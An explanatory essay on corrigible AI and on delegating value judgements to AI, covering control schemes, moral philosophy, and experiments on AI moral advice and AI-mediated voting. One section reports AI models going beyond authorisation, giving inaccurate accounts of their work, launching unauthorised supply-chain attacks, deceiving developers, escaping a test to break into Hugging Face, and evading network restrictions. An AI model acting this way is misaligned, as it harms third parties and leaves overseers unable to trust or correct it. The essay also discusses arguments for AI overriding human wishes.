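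One early proposal was to make an AI indifferent to being switched off. Suppose it expects 9 units of reward from continuing to run. Designers could also give it 9 units if people press the off switch, so that it loses nothing by being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit Nate Soares and his co-authors with a general method for changing an AI's goals in this way. But an indifferent AI also has no reason to keep the switch working, so if repairing the switch took any effort, the AI would leave it broken.

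Redwood Research hopes AI will take a more active role, handling the urgent dangers that advanced AI creates while remaining corrigible to some group of humans. Those humans would keep control of long-term decisions that depend on values, such as how people should govern the Earth. This is a version of the division of labour, though AI would handle much more than factual questions, including strategy and the design of later AIs.

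People would first defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, because less capable systems are easier to oversee and probably less likely to be deceiving them. These AIs would be roughly as capable as top human experts but might work more than 30 times as fast. They would then help make the next generation trustworthy, and each generation would do the same for the one after it, up to systems that no human could assess.

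Small failures could add up along such a chain. If each generation had an independent 1% chance of losing its obedience, obedience would have only about a 61% chance of lasting 50 generations (0.99^50). Redwood Research hopes that a good enough first generation would correct its own faults and build a better successor, so the risk shrinks with each step. It tentatively estimates that, with a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the dangers, even with only about a month's lead over the outside threats. But this assumes that people have already dealt with AIs that secretly plot against them, and Redwood Research says it is unclear how easy such a start would be to achieve.

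Even if an AI obeyed perfectly, people would still have to decide whom it should obey. A corrigible AI that belonged to a small group would let that group overrule everyone else, and it would carry out the group's mistakes. An AI that refused harmful orders would be safer if the wrong people controlled it, but it would have to judge which orders were harmful, which would give it back some of the discretion its designers were trying to remove.

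### Do current systems stay within their limits?

OpenAI's latest models are far from the superintelligence in these arguments, but they already do long tasks with little supervision, and in 2026 they repeatedly went beyond what people had authorised. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also gave less accurate accounts of what it had done than its predecessor did. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work.

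The inaccurate reports matter a great deal for the division of labour, because people can't apply their values to actions they don't know about. GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved in that it was less likely to give up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was hard to train a model to push through obstacles without also training it to push through limits. A locked door could be either, and a model that has learned to persist may treat it as an obstacle.

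Britain's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks before its release. It recorded how often the model carried out a supply-chain attack (corrupting software that other people will install) without being asked. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the results.

| Model | Runs with a completed, unauthorised attack |
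|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (smaller set of tests) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

GPT-6 Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers. In some runs it attacked targets after being told that anything not on a list was off limits. It sometimes noted that an action was out of scope but went ahead because it judged the action harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. This resembles the robot that acts at once because it trusts its own judgement more than the human's. A corrigible system would have stopped when it recognised the limit, however harmless the action seemed.

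These percentages don't show how often the model would do this in ordinary use. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. The increase from one model to the next could also partly reflect greater ability, because the figures count only completed attacks, and an older model that was equally inclined to attack might have failed more often.

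Some incidents happened outside simulations. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Eastern Eye reported that more than 1,000 agents were involved. The agents seem to have been trying to complete their assignment, which fits the idea that an AI may seek access and resources because these help with almost any goal. The incident doesn't show that the agents wanted power in general or planned to escape human control for good.

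On 20 September an agent that OpenAI meant to keep offline during a training run got through a gap in its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. People could still stop both the agent and the company's wider work, but Mint reports that the monitoring system took 15 minutes to raise the alarm and that the run continued for about another two and a half hours. That delay did little damage when the agent was only questioning a chatbot, but it could be far too long for a system able to copy itself to other computers within minutes.

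## Should value judgements be delegated too?

People would leave factual judgements to AI mainly because they expected it to be more accurate than they are. If its value judgements were also more accurate, people would seem to have the same reason to delegate those, and the division of labour would disappear. But philosophers still disagree about what value judgements are, and therefore about whether one can be more accurate than another.

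### Are there moral facts to discover?

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, people who approved of slavery were wrong in much the same way as people who thought the sun went round the Earth. A superintelligence that knew more and reasoned better would probably make fewer moral mistakes, so Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference would apply to questions about cruelty and fairness as well as empirical questions about floods.

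Other philosophers think value judgements express what people care about. On this view, residents who say that the old town is worth saving are expressing their concern for it, not describing something that a better instrument could measure. A superintelligence might predict what they would care about after more thought, but it would be right only if they really would care about those things. If the AI preferred open grassland to old towns, the residents would have no reason to agree just because it was more intelligent.

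Whether moral facts exist doesn't settle who should decide. Someone who rejects moral facts might still let AI choose, because it could predict people's considered wishes better than tired voters can express them. A realist needs grounds for thinking that AI can find the moral facts before delegating value judgements to it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for "artificial moral experts" assume both that moral expertise exists and that engineers could build it into a machine.

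A realist might also think that correct answers aren't enough. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat until a friend she trusts tells her it is wrong. Even if the friend is right, Eleanor can't say why, so she may not know whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too. Hills thinks people should try to understand moral reasons for themselves. That is a good ideal for Eleanor, but it matters less when others are suffering. A man who stops beating his dog because an adviser told him to has done better than one who keeps beating his until he understands why it is wrong.

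### The case for handing over

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. These AIs would do moral philosophy and change their values in response, instead of preserving the values people hold today.

One argument for delegating value judgements is that AI could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. Humans evolved without anyone trying to make them honest or compassionate, but engineers could try to make AI both. Another argument is that nearly all past societies did things that now seem monstrous, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that we may be making such an error about wild animals, which suffer in enormous numbers and count for nothing in most decisions. We could make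 another about digital minds if computer programs ever become conscious.

Moral mistakes could also do more harm as technology improves. Totalism, for example, ranks populations by their total welfare. Under a critical-level theory, an extra life is an improvement only if its welfare is above some level, say 10.

| Possible future | Value on totalism | Value on the critical-level theory |
|---|---|---|
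| 1 trillion lives with welfare 1 | 1 trillion | −9 trillion |
| 10 billion lives with welfare 50 | 500 billion | 400 billion |

A totalist would choose the first future, which is a catastrophe under the critical-level theory. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a reasonable compromise between moral theories would achieve less than a tenth of the best future's value, and that a future nobody steered would achieve less than a tenth of that.

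If the AIs concluded that there were no moral facts, they would aim for the compromise. They would act like a parliament in which each moral theory held seats in proportion to the share of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. If 50% of people would become totalists and 20% would accept a critical-level theory, those theories would get 50% and 20% of the seats.

Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing most decisions to AIs. People should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming. The AIs should be good at philosophy, and sometimes reach moral views that people don't hold. They should be willing to revise their values, but have preferences stable enough to change only for good reasons. They should be far more intelligent than people. And they should first prove themselves in lower-stakes jobs, such as running a company, and then spend a period advising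 humans, who would still make the big decisions.

Bentham's Bulldog argues against keeping AI permanently as a moral adviser, because giving humans a veto would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. People also tend to ignore moral advice they dislike. For example, many who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. The moral errors that remain after good advice will therefore tend to be the ones people least want to correct, so the case for full delegation is strongest where AI would act against people's wishes.

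### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence, proposed a form of delegation that stays closer to people's wishes. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act on the wishes that these improved people largely shared.

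Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't require moral facts, because its standard is what people would want. Suppose morality requires us to redesign nature so that wild animals stop suffering. The AI that Bentham's Bulldog favours would try to do this, whereas Yudkowsky's would do it only if people would want it after learning and thinking more.

Bentham's Bulldog expects that if something is objectively worth caring about, our ideally reflective selves would care about it. Their example is someone about to drink poison unknowingly, much like the man with the petrol in Williams's case. But learning the facts would stop either drinker only because he already wants to live. Someone could know everything about the lives of wild animals and still not care about them, unless we define "ideally reflective" to include caring about them.

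Yudkowsky saw several ways the extrapolation could fail. Small changes in how the AI carried it out might lead to very different wishes. A person's improved wishes might also conflict with each other, or be so far from her present views that nobody could explain them to her. He wanted the AI to require much stronger agreement to act than to refrain from acting. If, after reflection, 70% of residents would want to move the old town and 30% would strongly object, the AI might leave it where it was.

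That caution would prevent some disasters, but it would also favour whatever already exists. Someone would have to decide how much agreement was enough, how to weigh strong feelings and whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky hoped that the extrapolated people could revise such rules, but the AI would need some rules before it could extrapolate anyone's wishes, so its designers would have to make important value judgements first.

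In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers combining the two approaches. The AI would rule out anything morally impermissible and then choose from the remaining options the one that humanity's extrapolated volition preferred. This would protect people from being sacrificed for some greater good, provided morality permits the AI to spare them.

The AI company Anthropic sets out a similar order of preference in its guidance for its Claude models, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval. Anthropic hopes Claude will follow a "true, universal ethics" if there is one. If there isn't, Claude should follow the consensus that humanity's moral traditions would grow into. If there is no such consensus, it should follow the ideals in the guidance, as people committed to those ideals would refine them.

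### When neither option is better

An AI can't find the best choice if there isn't one. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people often face "hard choices", in which neither option is better but they aren't equally good either. She calls such options *on a par*.

In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Atay Kozlovski (2023) illustrates her view with a person choosing between careers in accountancy and music. Accountancy offers more security and music more artistic pleasure, and neither seems better overall. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year would make accountancy better. But the person might well be just as undecided with the extra money, so the careers can't have been equal.

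The expected utility formula gives each option a single number, so it can't represent two options that stay on a par after one improves slightly. If both careers have a utility of 100 and the extra money adds 0.5, the formula ranks accountancy higher. People facing a hard choice therefore couldn't supply the utilities that the division of labour requires, and an AI couldn't discover them.

As Kozlovski explains Chang's account, the chooser has to commit to one option, and the commitment gives her a new reason for it. By committing to music, she becomes someone who puts artistic pleasure ahead of security. Kozlovski concludes that people who delegate hard choices give up the power to shape who they are.

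Chang herself accepts that machines will make choices for people, but she wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a human when one arises. One rough method would use ranges of value. For example, residents might think a wetland is worth between 10 and 30 units and be unable to narrow this down.

| Savings from draining the wetland | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 5 | Keeps the wetland |
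| 20 | Asks the residents |
| 40 | Drains the wetland |

The method would miss part of Chang's idea, because a range can also represent uncertainty or vagueness. She thinks flipping a coin is permissible in those cases, but never in a hard choice.

A critic could reply that hard choices are cases of ignorance. Suppose the would-be musician thinks music might be better for her by up to 20 units or worse by up to 20. Adding half a unit to accountancy wouldn't decide the matter for her, even if one career were definitely better. A superintelligence might know which one. This explains many choices people make when young, but it seems less convincing for someone who has spent years in both careers and still can't rank them.

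Even if Chang is right, an AI that picked one of two options on a par wouldn't choose a worse outcome, but people would lose the chance to commit themselves. That loss would be serious in a marriage or a career, or when a city decides what kind of place to be, but much less so when the city chooses a colour for its bus shelters.

### How could anyone tell that AI was better at values?

In *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, an essay for the non-profit RadicalxChange, Matt Prewitt (2024) accepts that human value judgements are fallible and that AI might improve on them. But he argues that nobody could establish that it had, because values have nothing like the rules of chess, which determine who has won. Somebody would have to decide which of the AI's answers were right, and both ordinary users and philosophers might be wrong. Any formula for goodness would already assume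 a view of what goodness is.

If Prewitt is right, Magnus Carlsen is a poor model for a moral expert. The argument also undermines one of the tests Bentham's Bulldog proposes, which is to ask professional philosophers whether AI is better than the best humans at philosophy.

Prewitt adds that an AI's score could rise without its judgement improving. Suppose an AI correctly predicts 70% of the moral answers people would give independently. As more people copy its answers, its score will rise above 70%.

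| Share of people who copy the AI | Apparent accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 90% | 97% |

A defender of delegation can answer that we already tell better human moral advisers from worse ones without a neutral test. We distrust those who contradict themselves, get the facts wrong or always favour their own interests. We could judge an AI the same way. Researchers might train one only on texts from before 1800 and see whether it concluded that slavery was wrong.

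Such tests can expose a bad adviser, but a consistently cruel one could pass many of them. The slavery test also assumes that we are right about slavery. Most people would accept that assumption, but it doesn't help with questions on which the AI disagrees with everyone alive today, which are where handing moral judgements to AI would make the most difference.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, doubts that we know how to build a good moral reasoner. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) and related essays, he argues that we understand very little about how people make progress in philosophy. Programmers can test a program and mathematicians can check a proof, but philosophers have no comparable way to settle disputes, so it is hard to know what to reward an AI for. AI could therefore become much better at technology than at working out what to do with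 it.

An early system called MedEthEx shows the difficulty on a small scale. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, a medical ethicist trained it by scoring possible responses to cases on four duties, such as respect for a patient's autonomy, and saying which response was right. The system then tried to predict what that ethicist would advise in new cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Modern language models can learn from thousands of writers who disagree, but learning from them doesn't establish which ones are right.

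Bentham's Bulldog concedes that people can't verify answers in ethics the way they can in many other fields, but thinks the odds of building AIs that can solve ethics are decent. They add that an AI like an improved Claude would make better high-stakes decisions than humans even if it hadn't solved ethics. Dai's doubts also apply to humans, since people who don't know how to do philosophy might ruin the future too. But people who keep control can hand it over later, whereas a mistaken handoff might be permanent. Bentham's Bulldog would make an early handoff reversible through a legal process, which would help as long as the AIs respected it.

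### Why high ratings don't show that AI is right

Experiments have repeatedly found that people rate AI's moral advice highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults compared moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which were which, and rated GPT-4's higher on almost every dimension. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people also preferred GPT-4o's advice to that of *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

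*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from the same column. Its pilot compared 17 academics and clergy with relevant training, 69 business students and 100 members of the public. Participants who rated single pieces of advice found GPT-4's about as useful as Appiah's. Those who saw both, without knowing the sources, preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

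A second experiment, with 642 people, tested how much the source mattered.

| What participants saw | How often they chose AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

The jump from 27.4% to 46.8% may be partly due to a change in the question. The first group said whom they would rather get advice from, while the others said which piece of advice was more useful. The difference between the last two rows better measures people's reluctance to accept advice from a machine.

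Meincke and colleagues treat perceived usefulness as a measure of quality, but advice can seem useful because it is fluent, sympathetic or easy to follow. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes their result to style and notes that the human answers came from university undergraduates. Meincke and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by giving GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing to imitate, but they acknowledge that participants judged the substance and the writing together.

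Even if an AI imitated people's moral answers perfectly, that wouldn't show the answers were correct either. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares such an AI to a system that predicts how people answer mathematical questions, which would reproduce common errors such as the belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller. If most people shared a moral error, they might rate an AI highly for repeating it and poorly for correcting it.

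AI models have also given conflicting moral advice. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes putting two dilemmas to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each. In one, you can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the other, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a footbridge.

| Model | "Yes" to pulling the lever | "Yes" to pushing the man |
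|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.5% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 99.2% | 40.1% |

On the footbridge dilemma, o1-mini also said "no" 19.4% of the time, so it gave opposite answers to the same question. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that several models favoured doing nothing even more than people do. They also systematically favoured one answer, "yes" or "no", over the other, which people didn't do.

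GPT-4o and o1-mini are old models, and newer ones may be more consistent. But if people had approved of the advice from both, they would have approved of at least some bad advice. If values express what people care about, approval is better evidence that advice is good, since it shows something about what they care about. Even then, a person may like advice when she reads it and regret following it later.

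### Does being right give anyone authority?

Even if people somehow knew that an AI's moral judgements were better than theirs, the philosopher David Estlund would deny that this gave it the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines someone answering a would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that you should stop smoking, but that doesn't give her the right to force you to stop.

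Estlund holds that nobody may force laws on people without a justification that people with any reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who is morally wise, so wisdom doesn't give any group of moral experts the right to rule. On this view, people who reasonably doubted an AI's wisdom could reject its authority, even if they were mistaken.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano justifies democracy by appeal to equality in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He argues that because people disagree about justice, make mistakes and tend to favour their own interests without noticing, if a few decide for everyone, the rest can see that they aren't being treated as equals. Giving everyone an equal say treats them as equals in a way they can all recognise.

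Estlund's own work contains a strong reply to his objection. He describes a flight attendant who takes charge after a plane crash and orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger hasn't agreed to obey her, but it would be wrong of him to refuse, and Estlund thinks this puts him under her authority as if he had agreed. If a superintelligence could prevent a catastrophe, it might be equally wrong to refuse its orders. But the flight attendant's authority is brief, and the passengers can see why somebody needs to take charge. Neither would be true if people permanently handed their moral decisions to a superintelligence.

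Bentham's Bulldog has several replies to the worry that handing value judgements to AIs would disenfranchise people. We already let representatives decide for us and stop children from voting, which suggests that good decisions matter more than taking part in them. Humans could keep full control of the solar system while AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe, which most people care little about. And if human control were important, AIs that reasoned well about morality would realise this and leave people in charge.

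The comparison with representatives is weak, because voters can remove a representative who disappoints them. Leaving humans the solar system is a better reply, since people would keep control over nearly everything they now care about. The last reply assumes the AIs reason well about morality, which people would need to know before trusting them with the decision.

Another reply is that the argument from equality supports the handoff. If most conscious beings are eventually digital, letting only humans vote would disenfranchise the majority. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving AIs political rights and letting the handoff happen as they come to outnumber humans. In a city with 100,000 human residents and a million digital ones, humans would have about 9% of the votes, making them a minority, as many groups of voters already are.

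If digital minds have interests of their own, anyone who bases human control on democratic equality faces a serious difficulty, because equality may require giving those minds votes too. Nobody knows whether they will have such interests. Equal votes could also let a company choose the winner of an election by copying a digital mind a million times beforehand.

### AI that helps people agree

A city that refuses to delegate value judgements to AI can still use it to help residents reach a shared judgement. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, an AI system that searches for a statement that people with different opinions can all endorse.

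*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI mediation works. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predicted rankings as if they were votes. Participants then rank the best drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system writes new drafts in response to the criticisms, and participants vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

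Suppose five residents discuss a flood barrier, and the second model predicts these rankings.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Full barrier | Low barrier and restored wetland | No barrier |
| Two | No barrier | Low barrier and restored wetland | Full barrier |
| One | Low barrier and restored wetland | Full barrier | No barrier |

Only one of the five residents ranks the low barrier first, but three prefer it to the full barrier and three prefer it to no barrier. The system would therefore choose the statement supporting the low barrier.

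The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The AI wrote them in seconds, while people took several minutes. Groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities extra weight.

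Participants could reject what the AI wrote, and Tessler and colleagues don't intend its statements to be binding. So people kept the final value judgement, though the AI chose which compromises they saw. The AI also didn't check whether their opinions rested on true beliefs. Ann and Bob might both endorse a statement supporting the bridge, even though they wanted it for opposite reasons. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes the philosopher Volpe's objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with the kind of free discussion Habermas wanted.

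The groups had at most five members. For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest holding 100 discussions of ten people, combining the 100 statements in groups of ten, and then combining the ten results into one. People could check the statements at each stage. Nobody has shown that this works, and large groups might end up with bland statements that offend no one. People might also exaggerate their views to influence the result, particularly if real policies depended on it.

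Some people may not want to take part in AI-mediated discussions. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that the AI saves time for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back for the next round.

### Letting an AI vote for you

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin proposed giving each person an AI that votes on their behalf, to save them time. He was thinking mainly of online organisations whose members govern by voting and may face thousands of proposals. Members often hand their votes to a representative, but then have little influence over what the representative does.

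Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* describes Buterin's proposal for a private language model that would learn from a person's writing, preferences and stated values. The model would vote for the person on routine matters and ask them about important or unclear ones. Other AIs would summarise public debates and look for common ground. Buterin calls the idea of AI becoming the government "dystopian". Under his plan, each resident of a city of 100,000 would have a different AI voter trying to represent them.

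Some people are open to giving AI much more power than this. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* cites a 2019 survey of 2,576 people in eight European countries, in which 25% favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In a 2024 study, more than 60% approved of a system that gave AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest.

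Personal agents wouldn't have to be perfect if their mistakes were random. Suppose 520 out of 1,000 residents support a proposal, and each agent has a 5% chance of misreading its owner. About 26 supporters' agents will vote against and 24 opponents' agents will vote in favour, so the proposal will still pass with about 518 votes. But many agents might use the same underlying model and share its biases. If they misread 5% of supporters but no opponents, the proposal will get only 494 votes and fail.

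An agent must also decide which questions are important enough to refer to its owner. If it handles 1,000 proposals a year and refers 20, its judgement of what matters to her determines what she gets to decide. It might treat a change to a footpath as routine, not knowing that she walks there every morning to remember her husband. She could reduce the risk by listing subjects it must always refer, but she may not think to include footpaths until after the change.

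In *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, BeTrueCore, the developer of a rival voting system, accepts Buterin's account of the problem but wants people to cast their own votes, kept secret by cryptography. Secrecy would protect voters from social pressure, but it wouldn't give them time to read 1,000 proposals.

A city that used personal agents could check them by asking residents to cast their own votes on a random selection of proposals. If the agents' choices differed from the residents' in 50 of 1,000 votes, and the agents favoured developers in 40 of those 50, the city would have good reason to suspect a shared bias. Residents would need to vote before seeing their agents' choices. Otherwise, some would adopt the agent's answer, and the agents would appear more accurate, as Prewitt predicted.
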